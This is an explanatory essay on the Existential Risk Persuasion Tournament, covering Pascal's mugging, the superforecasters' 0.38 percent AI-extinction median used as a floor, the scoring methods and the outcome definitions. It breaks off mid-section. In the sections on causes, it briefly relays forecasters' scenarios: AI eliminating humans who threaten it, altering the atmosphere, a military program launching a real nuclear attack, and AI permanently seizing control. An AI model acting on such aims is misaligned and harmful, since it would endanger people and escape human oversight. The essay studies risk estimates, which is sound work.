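# The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's estimates as a floor for the probability of AI catastrophe

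## Pascal's mugging and the argument from low estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Participants estimated the chance of several kinds of global disaster, including human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Some were experts on these dangers, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions, mostly about politics and economics. The median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts, so about half of each group gave a lower estimate than its median. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, had little confidence in either number, but they called the XPT the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its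 kind to date.

Some people use the lower of the two figures as a floor. They argue that even if the doubters are right and the experts have exaggerated, a chance of roughly 1 in 260 is far too large to dismiss as a "Pascal's mugging", a case in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff appears to dictate what one should do. Judging that argument requires understanding how the mugging works, which takes a little arithmetic.

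### The mugger's sum

Decision theorists often compare risky options by their expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a lifeboat crew can go to one wreck and certainly save 3 people, or go to another with a 1 in 10 chance of saving 50 and otherwise save nobody. The expected value is 3 lives for the first trip and 0.1 × 50 = 5 lives for the second, so by this measure the crew should make the second trip, even though it has a 9 in 10 chance of saving nobody.

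Many people can accept that answer, but the rule applies however small the chance gets. If the chance falls to one in a million and the number of people rises to 50 million, the second trip beats the first by an expected 50 lives to 3. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal applied this reasoning to an infinite reward. He argued that because heaven is infinitely good, any chance at all that God exists makes belief the better bet.

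In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) described a version of Pascal's wager without infinities. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows denote operations that grow very fast. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the stranger's number, is a tower of exponents (three to the power of three to the power of three, and so on) about 7.6 trillion levels high.

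Yudkowsky had in mind a reasoner who follows Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which a hypothesis loses half its probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. Such a reasoner gives the stranger's story a very low probability. But 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to write, so the stranger can enlarge the threat by far more than the added complexity lowers its probability. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill a Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give more or less 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that would do this calculation and act on it. He would not pay the stranger himself, and would sooner question his own grasp of rationality, but he admitted that he had no satisfactory account of where the calculation goes wrong.

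*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a dialogue, with numbers small enough to check. A mugger who has forgotten his gun meets Pascal in an alley and asks for his wallet now in return for a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his word at perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal objects that a man who might repay 100 livres is much less likely to repay 20,000, and probably doesn't have them. The mugger then offers happy life instead of money, claiming to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite quantity of it by magic. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance (10⁻¹⁶) that the man has such powers and will use them as promised.

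The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal. At a promise of 10 quadrillion days the bet would be even. The mugger offers a hundred times as many, and the sum becomes

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days.

Pascal maximises expected value, counts 2,000 happy days as twice as good as 1,000, and has no aversion to risk. His principles imply that he should pay the mugger, and he does.

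The philosopher Peter Baumann proposed an obvious way out, which is for Pascal to believe the mugger less as the promised reward grows, as he did when the offer was in livres. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the same magic could deliver a thousand days or a quadrillion, so the mugger's credibility depends mainly on whether the magic exists, and the size of the promise hardly affects that. Baumann's solution works only if Pascal's credence shrinks at least as fast as the offer grows. Other philosophers would instead change the decision rule to let people ignore probabilities below a certain size.

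### The charge against concern about AI

Critics say that concern about AI extinction relies on the same reasoning. Extinction would prevent every life that might have followed, so the loss would be close to unlimited, and any probability of it, however speculative, would be enough to make it the top priority. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager and think it drives some of the AI safety community's conviction.

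Some calculations in the literature do resemble Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger supports his case with academic papers. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and holds a billion people on average, some ten quadrillion people could still come to exist. By the mugger's arithmetic, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of saving them all is worth one life. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. They calculate that, on their most restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth a million lives. They cite Bostrom's mugging and regard the reliance on tiny probabilities as one of the most plausible ways for their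 case to fail.

Most people who answer the charge of Pascal's mugging deny that the probability of AI catastrophe is tiny. A mugging needs both a tiny chance and a huge prize, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* objects that people sometimes use the term for high stakes alone. AISafety.info's *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* answers that people who worry about AI generally think disaster plausible, perhaps even probable. The blogger at Thing of Things asked people who work in AI safety how likely human extinction was within ten years, and reports in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* that they gave numbers like 10, 20 or 50 percent, sometimes 99, and never one in a sextillion. The blogger thought those answers much too high and guessed perhaps 1 percent, which is about the share of people who have red hair.

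This reply is only as reliable as the estimates it uses. Anyone who thinks the AI safety community has talked itself into its fears will not accept an estimate of 10 percent from one of its members. An argument that starts from the doubters' own estimate is less open to this objection, though Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters, too, are more likely than other people to have started out worried.

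### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument from low estimates goes like this:

1. The most sceptical group whose judgement deserves weight gives the catastrophe a probability *p*.
2. *p* lies above any reasonable threshold for neglect, meaning a probability below which one may treat a risk as if it were zero.
3. So nobody can dismiss the risk merely for being tiny.

The argument uses the superforecasters' median for *p*, which is about 38 trillion times the probability that Pascal gave his mugger. A rule for ignoring small probabilities can therefore set its threshold almost anywhere between the two, letting Pascal keep his wallet without excluding AI risk. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the point to lower figures, arguing that people who put a risk at 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, are mistaken to conclude that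 they are falling for Pascal's wager. People take ordinary precautions against even smaller risks. Greaves and MacAskill observe that nobody calls a cyclist a fanatic for wearing a helmet on a 35-mile ride, where the risk of death is about one in a million.

Step 3 concerns the probability of the catastrophe, whereas Pascal's calculation used the probability that handing over the wallet would bring about the reward. A reader of Thing of Things who works in AI safety pointed out that critics can still make the charge of Pascal's mugging about the second kind of probability, since the risk may be sizeable even if one person can change it only by a vanishingly small amount. Critics who make this version of the charge can accept all three steps.

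Premise 1 is more open to challenge than premise 2. One superforecaster who contributed to the tournament argued in an online discussion that if an estimate of 1 in 1,000 is relatively robust, it is a big mistake to call acting on it a Pascal's mugging, and that a 1 in 1,000 chance of something as bad as extinction probably justifies spending some small part of world output on prevention. But the forecaster did not claim that the estimate is that robust, and conceded that the case for trusting superforecasters' calibration on this question (whether things they call 1 in 1,000 really happen about once in a thousand times) is not all that strong. The forecaster instead took the low numbers to count against the argument for worrying, since it is a bad sign for a long, informal argument when careful people spend hours on it and remain unpersuaded. The low estimates used as a floor are therefore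 also evidence that the worry rests on weak reasoning.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a much stronger objection about robustness. They argue that forecasters' numbers are guesses, because forecasters have no similar past events to extrapolate from and no theory to derive an answer from, and that a good record on elections does not make the guesses better. To show that a forecaster could overstate every remote danger many times over and still have an excellent record, they imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one of them never answers below 1 percent. An examiner would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the more accurate forecaster score higher. They conclude that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates. Hickman (2024),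 who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique or rare events can still be useful, including for policy.

This is a serious objection to premise 1, but it differs from the mugging charge. Pascal thinks the probability is one in 10 quadrillion, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has good grounds for any particular number. If they are right, nobody has good grounds for calling the risk astronomically small. If someone does have a specific reason to think an AI catastrophe extremely improbable, then, as AISafety.info says, the dispute should be about that reason, and talk of muggings adds nothing.

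Greaves and MacAskill had used a floor of this kind a year before the tournament. They wrote that even a highly conservative assessment would give at least a 0.1 percent chance to an AI-driven catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse over the coming century. They got this figure by taking the low end of expert opinion, which they put at 1 to 10 percent, and dividing it by ten. They then estimated that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1 percent of such catastrophes, and multiplied the two to get a reduction in risk of 0.001 percent. An earlier version, quoted in the critical essay *Against longtermism*, simply assumed the 0.001 percent, whereas the later one derives it from two estimates that critics can dispute.

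Greaves and MacAskill offered their number as a highly conservative estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe, which is a wider category than extinction. Greaves and Tarsney repeat the usual definition in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. It covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and also the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential, which people might survive. The superforecasters were asked only about extinction, and over a somewhat shorter period, but their estimate was still nearly four times as high. This gives some support to the older figure, which the superforecasters had no obvious wish to confirm.

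### Three meanings of "floor"

People who call the superforecasters' median a floor may mean only that it is the lowest group median in one study. That is true, but it does little to establish a minimum probability, because about half of the superforecasters gave lower estimates and another study might have surveyed different people.

They may also mean that no group whose judgement deserves weight has given a lower estimate. This claim depends on which groups count as credible, and a single well-run survey with a lower median could overturn it.

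Or they may mean a bound on reasonable belief, so that anyone whose own probability is lower is making a mistake. *The basic argument for AI safety*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, reasons this way about timing, and says that "reasonable uncertainty" should allow at least a 1 percent chance of superintelligence within five years. A reader replied that the reasonable starting point gives any single decade a very small chance. Greaves and MacAskill make a similar but more guarded claim. They call it unreasonable to believe together that only 10¹⁴ people will ever follow us, that the risk of AI catastrophe is 0.001 percent, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove only 0.001 percent of that risk. They don't reject the low risk estimate by itself, and they grant that the matter is contentious.

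None of these senses of "floor" means a lower bound on the true risk, which could be far below or far above every forecast.

Premise 1 requires the lowest credible opinion, and the XPT median is only evidence of where that lies. A bound on reasonable belief would fully justify the "nobody can" in step 3, but no one has shown where such a bound is, so step 3 is weaker. A person may still hold that the chance is one in a billion, but she is then claiming to know better than the most sceptical people worth listening to, and she should give a reason.

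The floor does not have to be exact. If the lowest credible estimate were a hundred times lower than the superforecasters' median, it would still be about 1 in 26,000, which is hundreds of billions of times the mugger's odds. To defeat the argument, a critic would have to find a credible group whose estimate is near one in a billion, or make a good case for ignoring chances as high as 1 in 260.

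## How the 2022 tournament was run and what it found

The argument from low estimates assumes that superforecasters' doubts deserve weight, so it matters how FRI chose them, what it asked them to do and what it paid them for. The project began in the summer of 2021, when the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock applied for a grant to have experts and accurate forecasters estimate the risk of global disasters. Karger describes its origins in *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, a book with a table of his personal estimates, including a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century. Many people cited the table, but it gave only one person's opinion, and Karger and Tetlock could find no study that had asked a large group the same questions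 about all these dangers.

### Who took part

According to FRI's working paper, the tournament had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI in a forum post, swapped the two totals. Her own table shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, which is more than the 80 she gives as their total.

The superforecasters came from Tetlock's earlier research, where over a year or two they had very accurately forecast things like foreign elections and the price of gold. FRI found the experts by writing to research labs, university departments and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently sorted them by publications and work history, a third settled disagreements, and FRI offered places to the applicants with the most expertise.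 The final group had 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate, and 15 people who studied long-run risks in general. On the AI questions, FRI counts only the AI specialists as "domain experts", so the 3 percent estimate for extinction comes from about 30 people.

About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The movement looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and worry about AI is common in it. Similarly, 44 percent of the experts said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11 percent of the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that forecasters started out worried therefore fits the experts much better than the superforecasters, whose estimate serves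 as the floor.

Self-selection may still have raised the superforecasters' figure. Karger recalls that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong. Adding three very low estimates to a group of 88 would move the median by only a place or two in the ranking, but others may have stayed away for the same reason without telling him. The most alarmed experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to spend 50 hours forecasting them, which would have lowered the experts' figure.

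It is unclear what wider group the experts represent. Karger calls them a convenience sample and says they were perhaps younger than the people usually thought of as experts. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the results, includes an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried more about AI than most. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. But he met only a small fraction of the participants, and FRI says that its experts included well-published AI researchers from leading academic and industrial labs.

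Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters. One reader of the working paper put the rates at 51 and 19 percent, and Karger agreed in the interview that many more experts left, though he gave no figures. He considers this a big problem for measuring how much people changed their minds but a small one for the final medians, because he doesn't think the people who left would have changed their forecasts much. FRI seems to have kept the last forecasts of people who left early, since 30 of the 32 AI experts appear in the results.

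### Four rounds of forecasting

In the first round, each participant forecast alone. FRI then put superforecasters on teams with other superforecasters, and experts on teams with experts from every field, and asked them to discuss the questions and revise their answers. In the third round, it merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and everyone could revise again. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

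The tournament had 59 questions. Everyone had to answer the ones about existential risk, and each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much money would go into the largest AI training run by 2024. They had to explain their forecasts as well as give numbers, and they wrote more than five million words. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. He treats its forecasts as the best available estimates of future biological catastrophe but warns that they may not be correct.

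Karger, who followed the discussion as an administrator, found some exchanges excellent and others like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. One participant remembers people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. A few careless answers like these have little effect on a median, but a single absurdly high one could raise an average substantially.

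### Rewards for forecasts about 2100

FRI paid cash prizes to people whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates. For the short-run questions, it also set aside money for bonuses based on accuracy in 2024 and 2030. The bonuses used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people can expect to do best by stating their true beliefs.

The Brier score is a well-known example. It is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Someone who believes that an event has a 30 percent chance, and says so, can expect a score of

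0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

If she says 10 percent instead, her expected score gets worse:

0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25.

This method is no use for forecasts of extinction by 2100. Few people will work harder for ten dollars payable in 78 years, and nobody can collect on a correct forecast of extinction. Astral Codex Ten points out that survival would also be weak evidence about whose forecast was better. If humanity is still here in 2100, that will favour a 0.38 percent forecast of extinction over a 3 percent forecast by a ratio of only about 1.03 to 1, because the two forecasts imply survival probabilities of 99.62 and 97 percent.

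FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. For each long-run question it worked like this:

1. The participant gives her own probability. No payment depends on it.
2. She predicts what the superforecasters will answer and, separately, what the experts in the field will answer, without seeing either group's forecasts.
3. FRI compares her two predictions with what the groups actually answered, and she scores better the closer she came.

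Suppose Ana thinks a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening, and predicts that the median estimate will be 0.5 percent among superforecasters and 4 percent among experts. Ben thinks the chance is 0.1 percent, and predicts medians of 0.2 percent and 1 percent. The true medians turn out to be 0.4 percent and 3 percent. If the score is the sum of the squared errors, measured in percentage points, Ana gets 0.1² + 1² = 1.01 and Ben gets 0.2² + 2² = 4.04. Ana wins with the lower score, and she would have won even if she had put the chance of the disaster at 90 percent, because the score doesn't depend on her own estimate.

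Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, explain why asking forecasters to predict other people's answers might still lead them to work honestly on the question. If the other group is careful and well informed, and nobody can see its answers in advance, the best way to guess its answer is to think the problem through. Karger and his colleagues want everyone doing this to be the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour in which nobody could gain by changing strategy alone. Forecasters who colluded, or who all settled on a lazy default, could score well without thinking, so the organisers have to make those strategies impractical or unattractive. The incentive to think also depends on whose answers forecasters are predicting. Karger remarked in the interview that somebody paid to match a random person in New York might do best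 to answer 50 percent to everything.

Some experimental evidence supports the method. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had forecasters answer short-run questions. By Karger's account, about 1,500 members of the public were split into three equal groups. The first was not paid for accuracy, the second earned money for coming close to the truth, and the third for coming close to the superforecasters' answers. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first. It is unknown whether this holds for events 78 years away.

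The superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting other participants' forecasts, and in both groups the people who did this better tended to give lower estimates of risk. This may not be a good reason to trust the low estimates. Hadshar notes that the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. The superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting one another, which may only mean that they belong to a small community whose members have talked about forecasts for years.

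The 0.38 percent figure comes from step 1. Hadshar counts it as an advantage over ordinary surveys that the long-run forecasts were incentivised, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI's report mainly uses the answers that carried no reward. Predicting the superforecasters' answers may well have improved participants' own answers, but participants lost no money if their own answers were careless.

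### The estimates

The table gives the final median forecasts for AI. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period, and "extinction" means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Outcome | Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
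| Catastrophe | Domain experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | Domain experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The groups disagree most, in relative terms, about the near future. The experts' median probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about 8 times for 2100. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million. More than nine-tenths of the risk they saw by 2100 falls after 2050, so anyone who uses their 2100 estimate as a floor is relying mainly on a forecast about the second half of the century.

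FRI published 95 percent confidence intervals for its medians, and some readers found them surprisingly narrow. For the superforecasters' median on extinction from all causes, the top of the interval was about twice the bottom. These intervals show how much the group's median might have varied with a different sample of similar people, not how unsure each person was. If all 88 superforecasters had written 0.4 percent while thinking the true figure could be anywhere from one in a million to one in ten, the interval would have had zero width.

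Even the median was sensitive to who was in the group. The 78 superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey had a median of 0.225 percent for AI extinction in the tournament, so leaving out about ten people lowered the floor from roughly 1 in 260 to 1 in 440. That hardly affects an argument about mugger's odds, but it is a reason not to rely on the median's second decimal place.

The superforecasters put the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1 percent and of catastrophe at 9.05 percent. For nuclear weapons, their medians were 0.074 percent for extinction and 4 percent for catastrophe. They therefore considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, but only about half as likely to kill a tenth of humanity. For natural causes such as asteroids, their extinction figure was 0.0043 percent, almost the same as the experts'. Karger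 takes this agreement as a sign that the experts do not exaggerate every danger, since natural causes are the one risk with a usable historical base rate.

The superforecasters' separate extinction figures for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural causes add up to about 0.47 percent, less than half of their 1 percent total. This does not prove that anyone reasoned badly, because FRI asked about the total separately and medians of different questions need not add up. But it suggests that a superforecaster's estimate of a small but real risk could easily vary by a factor of two from one question to the next.

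The superforecasters' estimates were low, but both groups gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave more to nuclear risk than to AI only when FRI asked them to divide $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on any of these risks. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin.

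### Why the groups barely moved

FRI had hoped that months of argument would bring the two sides together. In the private first round, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.5 percent and the AI experts' was 6 percent. By the end, the medians were 0.38 and 3 percent. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, and the experts' median went from 12 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times. All the narrowing came from the experts, as the superforecasters moved slightly away from them. Karger does not put much weight on the narrowing. It is statistically significant by a standard test, but the test assumes that people forecast independently, and the participants had spent months talking to each other. He adds that the news at the time, when AI safety was getting more attention, might explain the experts' change equally well as persuasion.

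Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, that the stalemate is less puzzling if people with limited time and attention look for evidence that confirms what they already think. It would be more puzzling, they argue, if participants were ideal reasoners who weighed each piece of evidence and updated their beliefs by the rules of probability. They also suggest that people seek confirmation more freely when they won't be proved wrong in their lifetimes. In support, the paper reports that the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where events would soon show whether they were right. The same people also overestimated how worried everyone else was about AI in the long run.

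Both findings concern the people who worried most. They fit the idea that distance from feedback lets beliefs drift, but they don't show that the sceptics' beliefs didn't drift too, and the superforecasters were just as hard to persuade. A believer in AI risk could also reply that her long-run forecasts should be more extreme because she expects dangerous systems to arrive in decades, not next year.

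Some participants blame the format. McCluskey thought 59 questions were too many for effective persuasion, and would have preferred to focus on a few points, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Others recall that the two groups had already been working for months by the time they met, and that comment threads were poorly suited to sorting out complicated disagreements. In Karger's example of a stalled exchange, an expert would cite Ord's book to support a high estimate, and a superforecaster would reply that it was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence.

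FRI tested part of this complaint in a later project that dealt only with AI. It brought together 22 people, a worried side that put the risk by 2100 at about 25 percent and sceptics who put it at 0.1 percent. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic and converged very little, though Karger thinks they largely understood each other's arguments by the end. FRI also looked for questions about the next few years whose answers might bring the sides together, but the best one was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. Both sides gave roughly a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. Much of their disagreement was about timing. When FRI asked about the next thousand years, and about a wider class of disasters that included the loss of half the population with a large drop in wellbeing, the sceptics said 30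 percent and the worried side 40 percent.

These results make the low estimates weaker evidence against the case for worrying. If both sides mostly defended what they already believed, the superforecasters' resistance and the experts' confidence both show less about how good the argument is.

It is an open question which group deserves more trust. The superforecasters have the better record on short-run questions and may be less prone to groupthink. The experts know the technology, which matters more if AI is changing too fast for general good judgement to keep up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The choice matters less for the floor, because siding with the experts gives a higher probability. Both groups' estimates may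 also be too high, which would be a bigger problem for the floor. Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two estimates, because there is very little research on whether anybody can forecast rare events well. He advises people who need a number to try both 0.3 and 3 percent, and to be less sure of any conclusion that changes from one to the other.

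## What the questions counted as extinction and catastrophe

Both numbers Karger suggests trying are estimates of extinction, which the XPT defined very strictly. According to Hadshar, participants estimated the chance that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A disaster that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would not count as extinction, because it would leave 800,000 survivors, 160 times the threshold. The threshold for catastrophe was the death of 10 percent of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people in a population of eight billion.

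### When AI is the cause

The one-sentence wording leaves it unclear whether AI counts as the cause when people do the harm with its help. For example, a general might start a nuclear war on the advice of a faulty AI system, or a terrorist might use AI to design a virus.

The XPT teams' summaries of their discussions suggest that many forecasters had such cases in mind. Many members of one team mentioned a pathogen that AI might develop or release, by accident or on purpose. Another team worried that armed forces would adopt AI for strategic planning without understanding it and end up in a nuclear war. A third imagined a military computer virus that passes a test by launching a simulated nuclear attack, then launches a real one to prove its ability.

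In the passages Hadshar quotes, wars and pathogens come up mainly under the catastrophe question. On extinction, forecasters wrote more about an AI that gets rid of humans because they threaten it, or that makes the planet uninhabitable as a side effect, for instance by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding. A nuclear war started by AI might also count towards the tournament's separate question on nuclear weapons, so adding up the estimates for different dangers may count some disasters twice.

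Whether "cause" includes deliberate misuse by people matters most for those with low estimates. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes FRI's later project, in which 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants separately estimated the probability of three routes to extinction by 2100. The sceptics' medians were 0.03 percent for people deliberately using AI to wipe out humanity, 0.02 percent for an AI doing it intentionally, and 0.01 percent for an AI doing it unintentionally. The worried group's medians were 0.5, 12 and 3 percent. Leaving out misuse by people would remove about half of the sceptics' estimated risk, but only about 3 percent of the worried group's.

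In one of its follow-up questions, FRI asked XPT participants for the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. AGI here meant roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour. The superforecasters' median was 1 percent. Hadshar compares this with the 0.225 percent they had given for extinction caused by AI, and concludes that assuming AGI more than quadruples their estimate. But their median for extinction from any cause had already been 1 percent in the tournament, without any assumption about AGI, so some of the apparent increase may come from the change of question.

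### Disasters with survivors

Existential catastrophe also includes permanent losses that people survive, which the extinction question leaves out. For example, AI systems might take control for good but let people live, a dictator might use AI to make his regime permanent, or a war might reduce humanity to a few million people who never rebuild civilisation. Ord's 10 percent estimate covers outcomes like these and runs to 2120, so it is not directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

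For the 2023 project, FRI wanted something closer to Ord's definition but had trouble finding clear criteria for whether such a catastrophe had happened. It counted extinction and "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse qualifies if it begins before 2100 and keeps either world output below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population below one million continuously for at least a million years.

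This is still much narrower than Ord's definition. $1 trillion a year is $125 per person for a population of eight billion, so a dictatorship with a working economy would not qualify. A permanent collapse to three million people almost certainly would qualify, because each person would have to produce more than $330,000 a year to stay above the limit.

The table applies the definitions to some imaginary disasters, all of them caused by AI and beginning before 2100.

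| Outcome | Extinction (XPT) | Catastrophe (XPT) | Existential catastrophe (FRI, 2023) | Existential catastrophe (usual sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All but 4,000 people die within a year, and the survivors eventually rebuild | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A billion people die within a year, and society recovers | No | Yes | No | No |
| War leaves three million people, who never rebuild | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
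| A worldwide dictatorship lasts forever, without mass deaths | No | No | No | Yes |

Extinction destroys humanity's potential, so existential catastrophe must be at least as likely as extinction. There is a small exception because the XPT counts a population below 5,000 as extinction, and a few thousand survivors might rebuild, but this case is too unusual to change an estimate much.

Extinction by 2100 must also involve a catastrophe. The 78 years from 2022 to 2100 fit into 16 five-year periods. If no more than 10 percent of people died in any of them, the population in 2100 would be at least 0.9¹⁶, or about 18 percent, of its 2022 level. That is nearly 1.5 billion people.

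No such rule determines whether existential catastrophe is more or less likely than catastrophe. A pandemic that kills a billion people may do no permanent damage, and a permanent dictatorship may kill few people. FRI didn't ask the superforecasters for an estimate of existential catastrophe. Their other answers imply that it would have been at least 0.38 percent, but they don't imply an upper limit. A figure between 0.38 percent and their 2.13 percent for catastrophe is a natural guess, but someone who takes permanent dictatorship seriously could reasonably go higher.

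### The last few thousand people

A person who held both of the superforecasters' medians, 0.38% for AI extinction and 2.13% for AI catastrophe, would expect about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction. One team wrote in its summary that perhaps the most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people.

Another team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about 10,000 live in uncontacted tribes, which need nothing from the rest of civilisation. A third argued that an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate raccoons. One team thought that a tribe that isolated itself completely could survive even the worst possible bioweapon. The species would then survive, but the XPT would still count the result as extinction if the tribe had fewer than 5,000 members and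 nobody else survived.

This argument is fairly good for wars, diseases and AI systems that kill people who get in their way. It is weaker if an AI changes the atmosphere or climate, because that could kill people in remote villages without anything having to find them. Forecasters with higher estimates also replied that an advanced AI could develop technologies nobody has thought of yet.

Even where the argument works, it is only a reason to think that somebody would survive a catastrophe. It can account for much of the difference between the two medians, but it doesn't reduce the 2.13 percent chance that a catastrophe will happen, so it doesn't show that AI is safe.

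Remote populations seem to have reassured the superforecasters less about AI than about other dangers. The superforecasters' medians imply that about 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, and about 1 in 12 natural ones. The AI experts' medians imply 1 in 4 for AI. The superforecasters' ratio for AI is 1 in 100 for catastrophes by 2030 and 1 in 24 for those by 2050, which suggests that they expected later systems to be much better able to kill everyone.

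Hadshar cites Metaculus forecasts of 3.99 percent for an AI failure that reduces the population by more than 10 percent by 2100, and 1.9 percent for one that reduces it by more than 95 percent. The second probability is nearly half the first, but the 95 percent threshold is much less strict than the XPT's definition of extinction. A 95 percent loss would leave about 400 million people, 80,000 times the XPT's limit of 5,000. Metaculus and the XPT had different forecasters and asked different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

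All of these ratios are rough, because dividing the median answer to one question by the median answer to another may give a ratio that no forecaster believes. Suppose three forecasters put the probability of catastrophe at 1, 2 and 10 percent, and the probability of extinction at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 percent respectively. The medians are 2 and 0.5 percent, which suggests that one catastrophe in four ends in extinction. But the first forecaster thinks nine in ten would, and the other two think one in twenty would.

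### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

If sceptics and worried people disagree about AI mainly over whether remote populations would survive, their estimates should be much closer when the question allows for survivors. FRI's 2023 adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds, provides a test of this.

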